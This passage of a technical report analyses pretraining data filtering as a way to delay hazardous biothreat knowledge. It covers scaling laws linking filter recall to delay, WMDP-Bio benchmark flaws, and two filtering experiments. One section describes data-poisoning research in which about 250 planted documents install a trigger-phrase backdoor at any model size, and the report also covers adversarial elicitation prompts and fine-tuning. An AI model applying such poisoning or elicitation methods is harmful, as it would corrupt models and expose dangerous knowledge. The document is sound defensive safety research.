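On a logarithmic time axis, multiplying by $r$ slides the whole S-curve to the right by $\log(1/r)$ without changing its shape. For example, filtering at 90% recall reduces the share of examples that need a skill from one in ten to about one in a hundred. With the learning rate and starting strength used earlier, the skill then climbs from 5% to 95% strength between about times 83 and 377, instead of between 8 and 38. The climb takes about ten times as long, but it is equally wide on a logarithmic axis because in both cases it ends at about 4.6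 times the time at which it began.

The same goes for data, since the strength a skill reaches depends on the number of examples of it, $Dp$. Network size is different because each skill in the parity network needs four hidden units, whatever its rank. The tenth skill grows from nothing to full strength between 36 and 40 units, and the hundredth between 396 and 400. A filtered skill should therefore appear more abruptly as models get larger, at least when size is plotted on a log scale.

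None of the multiples depends on the skill's original frequency or the current size of models. With $r = 0.01$, a model needs 100 billion tokens to learn a skill it would have learned from one billion, and 100 trillion to learn one it would have learned from a trillion. For the same reason, the compute slowdown should be equal for small and large models trained with the same filter.

If skills in the forget domain follow the same power law as skills in general, filtering multiplies the domain's loss above its floor by $r^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, whichever resource is scarce. For $\alpha = 0.083$ and $r = 0.01$, this factor is about 1.42. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor would follow parallel lines for the filtered and unfiltered models, with the filtered model's line 42% higher.

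A 42% gap in loss and a 7,000-fold slowdown in compute are therefore two measures of the same effect. The slowdown is so large because loss falls so slowly with compute. This also makes the slowdown hard to measure precisely, since a 1% error in the loss above the floor changes it by about 28%.

### The margin

The multiples are relative to the scale at which the skill would first have appeared without the filter. Developers usually train well past that scale for most of the skills their models have, and the extra scale offsets part of the filter's effect.

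If a corpus has 10,000 documents relevant to some skill and 500 are enough to learn it, the margin, meaning the ratio of documents available to documents needed, is 20. A filter with 90% recall leaves 1,000 documents, so the model still learns the skill. A filter with 95% recall leaves exactly 500, which is still enough. Recall must therefore exceed 95% to keep the model from learning the skill at this corpus size.

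At 99% recall, 100 documents remain, a fifth of the 500 the model needs. A corpus five times larger, with the same filter, contains 500 and restores the skill. The full delay is still a factor of $1/r = 100$, but it is measured from a corpus one twentieth the current size, where the skill would have appeared without a filter. In general, if the margin is $m$, the corpus must still grow by a factor of $1/(rm)$, and if this number is below one, the filter has no effect.

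The difference is larger in compute. If model size also has to grow, making up a fivefold shortage of documents takes about 22 times the compute (with $\alpha = 0.083$), compared with 7,000 times for the whole delay. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* cites an estimate by Sevilla and Roldán (2024) that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, which is faster than the rough comparison of GPT-3 with the largest runs of 2025 suggested. At that rate, developers would reach a 7,000-fold increase in about six years and a 22-fold increase in about two, and better algorithms would shorten both periods.

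To suppress a skill with margin $m$, a developer needs a filter with a recall of $1 - 1/m$. A skill at the edge of what current models can do might have a margin of 2, and a filter that catches just over half of its documents would remove it for now. A margin of 20 requires more than 95%, and a margin of 1,000 requires more than 99.9%. Scaling up raises the margin of every skill. To keep a skill out while the corpus grows tenfold, a developer has to cut the share of documents the filter misses tenfold, say from 1% to 0.1%.

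The threshold in this example is sharper than it would be in practice. Under Nam and colleagues' formula, a network with 100 of the 500 documents it needs reaches about 11% of full strength, although the networks they trained learned less than this from few examples.

The threshold is a bigger uncertainty, since nobody knows how many documents a large language model needs to learn a given hazardous skill. If a single document were enough, the margin in the example would be 10,000. Even a filter with 99.99% recall would then miss one document on average, and it would miss at least one about 63% of the time if its misses were independent. Larger models also tend to learn more from the same data, so the threshold may fall as models grow, which would raise the margin even if the corpus stayed the same size.

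### When nothing is left, and when the corpus cannot grow

As $r$ approaches zero, all the multiples grow without limit. In the model of Nam and colleagues, a skill with no examples in the training set stays at its starting strength, however long training lasts and however large the network is. In that model, a filter that removed every example would prevent the skill instead of delaying it.

This result holds only if skills are independent, as they are in the parity task. If a model can build the missing skill from others it has learned, it may acquire that skill without any documents about it.

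It is also hard to establish that $r$ is zero. A filter that catches all of a sample of 1,000 labelled documents could still miss up to 0.3% of such documents in the rest of the corpus, at 95% confidence, assuming the sample is representative. A leftover share of 0.3% gives a delay of about 330-fold in data, which is long but not permanent.

A skill can also stay out of reach when some documents remain. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* starts from the observation that training compute is growing faster than the supply of human-written text, so that developers will increasingly train larger models on repeated passes over the same corpus. For this setting it gives the number of skills a network learns as

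$$n(N,U) = \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{U^{1/(\alpha+1)}}\right)^{-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ is the number of unique tokens, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. As $N$ grows, the first term vanishes and $n$ approaches $U^{1/(\alpha+1)}/B$. More parameters do not raise this ceiling. If filtering has pushed a skill to a rank above it, no network trained on that corpus learns the skill.

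In the example, 100 documents remain, but the model needs 500. If the corpus cannot grow, making the network a thousand times larger does not help. More passes over the same text do not help either, because the threshold is a number of examples in the training set, and repeating them adds none. A tenfold delay in data might therefore last much longer than a tenfold delay in compute, since it ends only when someone finds or writes more text.

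The paper's small-scale experiments support the form of this law. The team trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. Extra text helped large models more than small ones, as expected if small models run out of capacity before they run out of data. The standard additive formula, which assumes extra text helps equally at every model size, had a typical error of 0.027 in the loss. The skill-based law had an error of 0.013, and adding an adjustable constant for how sharply one limit gives way to the other reduced it to 0.008. However, these fits are to average loss, which can follow the law even if individual skills break the threshold rule.

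Developers can also get more out of the text they have. The same team added a second training objective, in which the model predicts text from inputs with randomly hidden tokens. This lowered the average loss about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text would. If rare skills benefited equally, and if such gains multiplied, about six gains of this size would make up for a fivefold shortage.

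### Observations that would contradict the prediction

A single filtered model can't refute the prediction, because some value of $r$ or some margin would account for any delay it shows, and developers know neither precisely. In a test with several scales or levels of recall, preferably with a count of the relevant documents that remain, the following results would count against the prediction.

- The delay changes with scale although the filter stays the same. Rathi and Radford found a compute slowdown that grows as models get larger, which already disagrees with a constant multiple. They also raise the opposite possibility, that sufficiently capable models might learn from the few samples that slip through, in which case the slowdown would eventually shrink.
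- The delay depends on recall in some other way. Cutting $r$ tenfold should multiply the delay in data by ten and the delay in compute by about 84 (for $\alpha = 0.083$). When Rathi and Radford flipped a growing share of their classifier's labels at random, the slowdown fell as a power law in the error rate, which is the right general form. But their error rate also includes harmless tokens that the filter removed by mistake, so the slope they observed does not directly test the exponent.
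- The filtered learning curve, plotted against the logarithm of training time or data, has a different shape. It might level off below the unfiltered curve, for instance, which would mean that the filter lowered the ceiling as well as moving the curve.
- A larger network learns the skill from a fixed corpus in which smaller ones, trained for just as long and with room to spare, could not. The number of documents a model needs would then depend on its size.
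- A model acquires the skill although the corpus contains no documents that teach it. This would show that skills are not independent, and $r$ would no longer determine the delay.

More basically, the derivation fails if language models learn common and rare facts of similar difficulty at about the same point in training, because making a fact rarer would then not delay learning it. Researchers can check for this in ordinary models, without filtering any data.

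## Do real language models learn rarer knowledge later?

The predicted delay depends on models needing more scale to learn rarer knowledge. This is harder to test on ordinary text than on the parity tasks, because common and rare facts also differ in difficulty, wording and how closely they relate to other facts. Filtering mainly changes how often a fact appears, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that vary the frequency of one kind of fact and hold everything else constant.

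### Loss on individual tokens

Michaud and colleagues looked for separate skills in Pythia, the model family whose loss gave them the exponent of 0.083. They ran models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, on about 10 million tokens of test text and recorded the loss on every token. Losses near zero were the most common, but the rest were spread widely. If each token needed one skill, as in the parity task, the losses should instead have clustered around two values, one for learned skills and one for missing skills. Most of the average loss came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had given a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000.

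The team then followed single tokens from the smallest model to the largest. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. If skills are discrete, most tokens must draw on more than one of them, so the assumption of one skill per example fails for most ordinary text. A filter might then delay only part of the improvement on a question, because the other skills the question requires would be as frequent in the data as before. Michaud and colleagues point out that the sharp drops may be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

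In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 6 billion parameters in more than 110 runs. They found that the loss on a typical token stays level, falls over a short interval and levels off again. The loss on a given token falls at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. The rate at which models learn new tokens declines during training, roughly as a power law, and the times at which tokens are learned are enough to reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve.

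Learning looks more discrete here than in Pythia, but the method favours that result. Wang and colleagues fit a single S-curve to each token to find its largest drop, so a token that improves in several smaller steps still gets one learning time. They report that learning times agree with the usual expectations about token frequency, but a rare fact can consist entirely of common words.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure the frequency of skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those for which training would adjust the parameters in similar ways, on the theory that similar adjustments indicate a shared mechanism. One group, for example, contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence. Between the 100th and the 1,000th largest group, size fell as a power of rank with an exponent of about 1.24, compared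 with the 1.08 that the loss curve implies. The team puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the figures are compatible but the test is weak. If 1.24 were right, $\alpha$ would be 0.24, and a filter with 99% recall would multiply the required compute by about 4,100 instead of 7,000.

### Invented biographies in web text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented several hundred thousand people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They used templates to turn these details into biographies, and changed the order and wording each time a biography appeared. Since the details are random, a model cannot work out one person's birthplace from another's, or from anything on the web. The facts are also about equally hard to learn, and the researchers knew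 how often the model saw each one.

Gu and colleagues mixed the biographies into ordinary web text and trained Pythia-architecture models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthplace is", and checking whether it completed the sentence exactly.

One experiment trained models of different sizes on 32 billion tokens each. A set of 320,000 biographies made up a fixed share of each model's training text, from 10% to 40% depending on the run. Small models learned almost nothing from the biographies. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%, and that size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the text.

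Accuracy jumped in the same way when the team kept the model's size fixed and varied the share of biographies in its training text. A model with 70 million parameters scored near zero until that share passed a quarter, and improved steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies to learn scored near zero when the share was 30% and about 80% when it was 40%. The jumps also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

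Longer training did not enable the small models to learn the biographies. At a share of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model's accuracy remained near zero even after it had trained for 16 times as long and seen each biography about 3,000 times.

This result limits the rule that a skill $1/r$ times rarer takes $1/r$ times as many training steps. For the 70-million-parameter model, the rule held while biographies made up more than 40% of the text. Below that, the required time grew much faster. At a share of 25%, it was more than 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted, and more than twice what an exponential curve predicted. In practice, a developer can therefore overcome the delay by training longer only if the network is large enough.

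Gu and colleagues found similar jumps for a simple procedure, calculating the slope of a line through two points. They replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a mathematics corpus with worked examples, with new random coordinates in each. The result matters because hazardous capabilities involve methods as well as facts, although calculating a slope is much simpler than laboratory methods.

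### Why small models miss rare facts

Gu and colleagues attribute the jumps to competition for capacity. A model can store only a limited amount of information, and training favours whatever lowers the average loss most. The best strategy is like packing a knapsack by putting in the items with the most value per kilogram first.

Storing one more bit of a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to the fact's frequency $f$. Storing more about web text brings diminishing returns. If the loss on web text is $C + A M^{-\alpha}$ for a model of capacity $M$, one more unit of capacity lowers it by $\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. When the facts are a small part of the mix, storing them becomes worthwhile at about

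$$f_{\text{thres}} = \alpha A\, M^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

A small model gains more from learning web text than from learning the facts, so its capacity goes to web text. As models grow, the gain from web text shrinks until learning the facts brings a larger gain. Facts that appear equally often reach this point at the same model size, which produces the jump.

The formula can be rearranged to show that the required size is proportional to $f^{-1/(\alpha+1)}$, the same relationship that gave the parameter multiple for filtering. Gu and colleagues reach this relationship without assuming that web text consists of discrete skills, which is the assumption that the Pythia results make most doubtful.

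To measure the exponent, they divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. Together the biographies made up 1% of the training text, so the average one took up about a millionth of it. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80%. This threshold fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152. Their separate measurement of the loss on web text gave $\alpha \approx 0.283$, which predicts an exponent of 1.283.

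We can use these exponents to calculate how much a larger model lowers the frequency threshold for learning a fact. We can also calculate what recall a filter would need to offset that drop for a fact that was just frequent enough for the smaller model to learn.

| Growth in model size | Threshold falls by (fitted, 1.152) | Threshold falls by (predicted, 1.283) | Recall that cancels the fitted fall |
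|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.2 times | 2.4 times | 55% |
| 10 times | 14 times | 19 times | 93% |
| 100 times | about 200 times | about 370 times | 99.5% |

A filter with 99% recall would raise the required model size about 54-fold. The estimate from Pythia's loss curve was 70-fold, so two quite different measurements give similar delays. Both measurements rely on fairly small models, and measured from today's scale, the delay would be smaller for a fact with a large margin.

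Near the threshold, small changes in frequency have large effects. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mix in which Wikipedia biographies made up 10%. They then added compact lines giving each person's name, birth date and occupation. Adding lines equal to 30% of the original biographies' length roughly tripled the frequency of the facts, and the model learned about 20 times as many of them. A filter that cuts frequency threefold might therefore reduce learning by a similarly large factor. The result also suggests that compact material matters more than its length implies, so a filter that catches long articles but misses tables and summaries could leave more knowledge in the data than its recall, measured in tokens, indicates.

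Capacity may not explain everything. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained networks of different widths on a mixture of artificial tasks. In one experiment, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied the missing examples together, which kept its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and forgot it as training on common tasks resumed. Wider networks retained more and built on it the next time. Such forgetting could explain why Gu and colleagues' small models learned so little from thousands of repetitions.

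Huang and colleagues also inserted new tasks at controlled frequencies into the training text of OLMo, a family of open language models. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger ones learned the rare and complex tasks. In the artificial setting, even the small networks had enough capacity for any one task by itself, so a model that fails to learn a task from a mixture may still have the capacity for it.

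### Facts from ordinary sources

Gu and colleagues checked their threshold law on existing models with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a database of facts. Counting how often each fact appears in a modern training corpus is difficult, so they used monthly views of the matching Wikipedia article instead. For each model, they found the popularity above which it answered at least 60% of questions correctly. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power law with model size, but at different rates.

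This evidence supports the direction of the effect more than its size. Page views measure what people look up, which may differ from what they write about. Each model family also has only a few sizes, so its exponent is uncertain.

According to *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Kandpal and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that models answer questions about an entity more accurately when more training documents mention it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites their further finding that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size in the BLOOM family. These are correlations across different facts, and frequently mentioned facts may also be easier to learn or appear in more varied contexts.

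Two further studies follow learning during training. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses counts of short word sequences in the corpus to predict when models with 70 and 160 million parameters will learn particular facts. The predictions are typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, which is far better than predictions from shuffled labels. However, assuming that every fact is learned at the same time is off by a factor of only about 2 in two of the three cases tested, though it does much worse in the third. The counts therefore help predict timing, but sometimes do little better than a single guess for all facts.

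*LMEnt* (2025) tracks a one-billion-parameter model on PopQA and finds exceptions to the pattern that models learn common facts more readily than rare ones. The model learned some facts mentioned only one to ten times in the corpus and forgot some mentioned more than a thousand times. A filter that leaves only a few documents about a fact therefore cannot guarantee that the model won't learn it.

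### Share of the corpus or number of documents?

When a corpus grows but the number of documents about a skill stays the same, those documents make up a smaller share of the corpus. The added text hinders learning of the skill if learning depends on that share, but makes no difference if it depends on the number of documents.

Research on data poisoning provides evidence on this question. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to make a model misbehave. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until it encounters the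 trigger, and then produces gibberish.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack was just as effective on the largest model, even though the share was about 22 times smaller.

By itself, this does not contradict the threshold law of Gu and colleagues. The largest model was also about 22 times the size of the smallest, and over that range Gu and colleagues' fitted exponent lowers the threshold frequency about 35-fold, so the larger model could learn from a smaller share of the data. Separating the two explanations requires keeping model size fixed. Souly and colleagues did this by training their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents. They found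 the same when they trained a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, with poisoned samples making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data.

A large count is not always enough, as the 70-million-parameter model trained on each biography 3,000 times shows. The results probably differ because the biographies required the model to store much more than the trigger did. Hundreds of thousands of biographies compete with web text for limited capacity, whereas the trigger is a single rule that even the smallest poisoned model had room for. Learning that rule also improves prediction on hundreds of tokens in each poisoned document. Share of the training data seems to matter most when capacity is scarce, and count seems to matter most when the model has room but few examples. Count may well be the better guide for a small body of hazardous knowledge and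 a very large model. Diluting that knowledge in a larger corpus would then offer little protection, and the documents a filter misses would add up towards the threshold $\tau$.

A planted trigger resembles a hazardous skill in being rare and having little effect on the rest of the text, but it differs in two ways. The trigger phrase is identical in every poisoned document, whereas documents about a laboratory method use different words and cover different parts of it. This suggests that a hazardous skill needs more than 250 documents. The trigger is also arbitrary, so nothing else in the corpus helps a model learn it, whereas a model may already know much of the science behind a hazardous method. This suggests that a hazardous skill may need fewer documents. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Their result therefore supports a threshold based on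 the number of documents, but doesn't show what that number is for hazardous knowledge.

When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching behaviour gradually weakened. Leftover documents could therefore have more effect near the end of pretraining than the same number near the beginning.

### Other influences on the order

Models trained on different data learn skills in a similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tracks 91 simple and combined tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, including some trained mostly on natural language and one whose data emphasised code. The models first learn to copy text, then to make simple changes such as capitalising a word, then to change word forms, and then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge. The rank correlation between two models' orders averages 0.81, where 1 means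 identical orders.

If frequency alone set the order, the order should have varied more between corpora, unless these basic skills are about equally frequent in all of them. The study does not measure the skills' frequencies, so either explanation is possible. The agreement also drops substantially when a skill counts as learned once a model reaches a set fraction of its own best score, rather than a fixed accuracy.

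*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* combines frequency and difficulty in one formula. The time to learn a skill is proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa}{p},$$

where $p$ is the share of examples that need the skill and $\kappa$ is how hard it is to learn given what the model has already learned. In a test with 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, more frequent tasks generally came first, with a rank correlation of $-0.80$ between frequency and learning time. Another test used pairs of tasks in which one built on the other. When the more advanced task was only slightly more frequent, networks learned the basic one first. When it was five times as frequent, they learned most of the advanced tasks first, apparently by a direct route. The study has not tested the formula on natural language.

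Under this formula, making a skill 100 times rarer multiplies its learning time by 100 whether the skill is hard or easy, provided $\kappa$ stays the same. This makes unequal difficulty less of a problem for the filtering prediction, which is that a skill appears later when it becomes rarer, not that all skills appear in order of frequency.

The proviso may fail because other training can make a skill easier to learn. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compares models trained on the same natural text, some of which were first trained on artificial data. After 100 billion tokens, the models that started with formal logical derivations averaged 87.4% on 17 basic tasks, against 77.3% for those trained only on natural text. Starting with artificial data based on algorithms gave no improvement. A filtered model also learns more about permitted subjects before it has seen enough examples of the hazardous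 skill. If that learning halved $\kappa$, a hundredfold delay would shrink to fiftyfold.

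## What did filtering do to biothreat knowledge, and what can the benchmarks show?

Researchers have much less control over how often a model sees a fact in real text about biological threats than they do with invented biographies or planted triggers. The evidence on filtering such text comes mainly from two 2025 experiments. O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, then compared the models' answers to questions from the same benchmark. Filtering lowered scores in both experiments, but the size of the drop depends on which questions are counted and how they are scored.

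### A benchmark of proxy knowledge

The benchmark is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues released in March 2024. Subject-matter experts developed the questions, and the project, including its collections of scientific papers, cost more than $200,000. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option questions on six topics: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics (building viruses from genetic material), enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells), and expanding access.

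A public test of how to make a weapon would itself be hazardous, so the questions cover proxy knowledge. One is about which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which gene-therapy researchers also need to know.

A model that guesses blindly scores 25%. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is $s = k + (1-k)/4$, which gives

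$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

By this formula, a model that scores 40% has learned a fifth of the answers. But the formula assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge can do no better than chance, and on WMDP-Bio such a model can do much better.

### Guessing from the options alone

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the benchmark. When they gave three open models the four options without the question, Llama 3.3 70B picked the right one 55% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51% and OLMo 2 32B 50%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its reported knowledge ends in December 2023, before the benchmark came out.

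The team therefore made two repaired versions. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly and kept the other 868. The second is a cloze evaluation, in which the model is given the question but not the list of options. They calculated the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "both A and C" among the options, which left 1,076.

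The first repair is incomplete. The three models' overall scores imply that they still averaged about 30% on the remaining 868 questions when shown only the answer options. A model could therefore score several points above chance on this set without knowing the answers.

The repair may also remove questions that do test knowledge. In one dropped question, each option is a full statement about an influenza enzyme. A model that knows some virology can recognise the true statement without seeing the question.

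### One unfiltered model and two filters

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. Half of the last 50 billion did too, and the rest were mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and examples of following instructions. They included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio and the filters would have something to remove. They stopped training once that model passed 50% on the full benchmark.

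The keyword list came from 15,231 papers that WMDP's makers had marked as relevant to biothreats. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from each paper, then checked whether each term was relevant by itself. A term could stay on the list only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled collection were in these papers.

The strong filter removed every document containing two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage (about 35 million of 410 million) and 9.36% in the final mixture. The weak filter worked the same way in the first stage. In the final mixture, it removed a flagged document only if a classifier also labeled it relevant, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Building and running the weak filter added 0.61% to training compute.

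All the models trained on the same number of tokens, with the filtered ones rereading a little of their text to make up the difference. The team reported these scores:

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, 868 repaired questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, 1,076 cloze questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
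| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

On the 1,076 cloze questions, both filtered models score close to the 25% expected by chance. Luck alone can move a score by about 2.6 points either way, so neither result differs clearly from chance. On the repaired multiple-choice questions, the filters removed only about half of the score above chance. The strong filter removed 42% of it and the weak filter removed 50%. The two filters do not differ reliably on either test.

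General performance barely changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered it by almost nothing. The weak filter's apparent gain of seven points on LAMBADA is not good evidence that filtering helps, because the unfiltered model scores 47.1% in one of the paper's tables and 51.9% in another. The proxy-knowledge scores also vary between tables, but by less than a point.

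The team tested ordinary biology separately, using MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They chart the results without exact figures and describe the filters' effect on general capabilities as minor. They claim no net loss only for subjects outside biology.

### What moved the scores?

Filtering might have lowered the scores by removing examples of multiple-choice questions, leaving the model less familiar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice examples, after removing any that contained terms on their list. Both models gained about two points on the repaired questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten. The filtered model's lower score therefore probably reflects missing knowledge.

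Filtering lowered scores more on the 405 dropped questions than on the repaired set. The unfiltered model got 73% of the dropped questions right, the weakly filtered model 57% and the strongly filtered model 49%. Filtering out biology should have made little difference if a model could answer these questions by tricks that require no biology, such as choosing the longest option. Guessing well from the options must therefore depend partly on what a model has read about the subject, so the repaired set may understate how much knowledge the filters removed.

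Biological text can also raise scores without teaching correct answers. The team had another model rewrite the papers on biothreats with false details, then added the rewritten papers to the final training mixture. They expected this misinformation to suppress biothreat knowledge further, but the filtered models scored higher on several tests. They suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. A gain of a few points on WMDP-Bio is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything hazardous.

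The cloze questions avoid most of these shortcuts but are less sensitive. Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, scores nine points higher than O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model on the repaired multiple-choice questions, but about the same on the cloze questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72% on the full benchmark and 46% on the cloze version. A model with a fair amount of knowledge can still do poorly on the cloze questions, because it must assign a higher probability to the benchmark's exact wording than to three alternatives. A model that scores at chance on the cloze questions and 34% or 35% on the repaired multiple-choice questions may therefore still have some knowledge.

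Prompts designed to draw out more knowledge produced similar results. The researchers put 16 solved questions in front of each test question, and separately searched for a string of characters that would raise the number of correct answers. The filtered models resisted these prompts well, especially on the cloze questions. They resisted the solved examples better than the unfiltered model did, but less well than a model protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up. Circuit breaking also led to slightly lower scores than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and slightly higher scores on cloze questions. Filtering had a larger advantage under adversarial fine-tuning.

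### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. They started by comparing ways of recognising harmful documents, which differed greatly in cost:

- A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each document with a written set of rules describing harmful content.
- A much smaller model learned to classify documents from labelled examples.
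- A pair of models estimated how predictable each document was. One of them specialised in harmful text, and a document that it predicted much better than the ordinary model did counted as harmful.
- A very simple classifier used only the words and word pairs in a document.
- A string search counted names on a list of hazardous entities.

No labelled documents existed, so the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful ones by answering WMDP questions and harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The team then compared the classifiers, but not the string search, by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The large model with written rules scored 0.96 and the small trained model scored 0.94. If the small model's precision and recall were equal, it would miss about 6% of the harmful documents, though this estimate applies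 only to documents like these synthetic ones.

The team used the small model because running the large one over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute. Adding the string search did not consistently improve the results. The team also read samples of the real documents that the classifier had flagged and judged that they matched the intended target. This check can reveal false alarms but not harmful documents that the classifier missed.

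The researchers then trained pairs of models on the same number of examples, one with the filter and one without. At the threshold they highlight, accuracy on WMDP questions was 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Chance is 25%, so filtering cut the part above chance by 33%, from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the formula for $k$, the share of questions answered without guessing fell from about 12% to about 8%.

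The team found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general exam questions, or chemistry and biology. Stricter thresholds mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, the permitted subjects closest to the material the filter targets. Because the team chose which threshold to highlight after seeing results for several, the 33% figure may be somewhat too favorable.

### Why the two effects differ in size

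The fairest comparison uses the full benchmark, because Chen and colleagues do not mention removing questions that models can guess. On that version, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered the score by almost 13 points, from 52.8% to 39.9%, compared with a 2.9-point drop in Anthropic's experiment. As shares of the unfiltered models' scores above chance, the drops are much closer, at 46% and 33%. The difference in points comes mostly from how much the unfiltered models knew. Anthropic's scored only 8.7 points above chance, so even a perfect filter could not have lowered its score by 13 points without making it do worse than guessing.

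The two teams also had different goals. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much in order to miss as little as possible, while Chen and colleagues looked for a threshold that left harmless abilities intact. Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the corpus they removed, so nobody can compare the two filters at equal strictness.

What each filter targeted probably mattered too. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from the same collection of papers that WMDP's questions came from, so their filter was well matched to the test. It might remove less of the hazardous knowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues trained their classifier to find harmful text, but WMDP's makers chose facts that are not harmful in themselves. A classifier that correctly kept ordinary virology papers would leave much of the tested knowledge in the corpus. The filter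 in Anthropic's experiment could therefore have had a larger effect on truly hazardous knowledge than the smaller fall in score suggests, but the benchmark can't show whether it did.

### What a near-chance score says about delay

O'Brien and colleagues' cloze result shows that a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion filtered tokens did not acquire the tested knowledge in a form this test detects. It does not show at what scale a filtered model would acquire that knowledge.

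The skill-frequency formulas show how wide the possibilities are. With the keyword list's measured recall of about 98% and $\alpha = 0.083$, the predicted delay is 50-fold in data, 37-fold in parameters and about 1,900-fold in compute. Scaled up from this experiment, the filtered model would catch up at about 255 billion parameters and 27.5 trillion tokens, or $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, less than half the compute of the largest training runs of 2025. For comparison, the company Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Beam has 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for each token.

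If the filter missed 10% of the relevant documents in real web text instead of 2%, the predicted delay in compute would be only 84-fold, and the knowledge would return at about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The model that O'Brien and colleagues trained could score near chance in either case. These projections depend on the theory's assumptions.

The unfiltered model also had a small margin, because the team stopped training it soon after it passed 50%. On the repaired questions, it scores 43%, compared with 58% for OLMo-2 7B and 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two other open models of similar size. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the gap to those models' longer training and better-tuned settings. The same filter might leave more of the knowledge in place in a model trained for that long.

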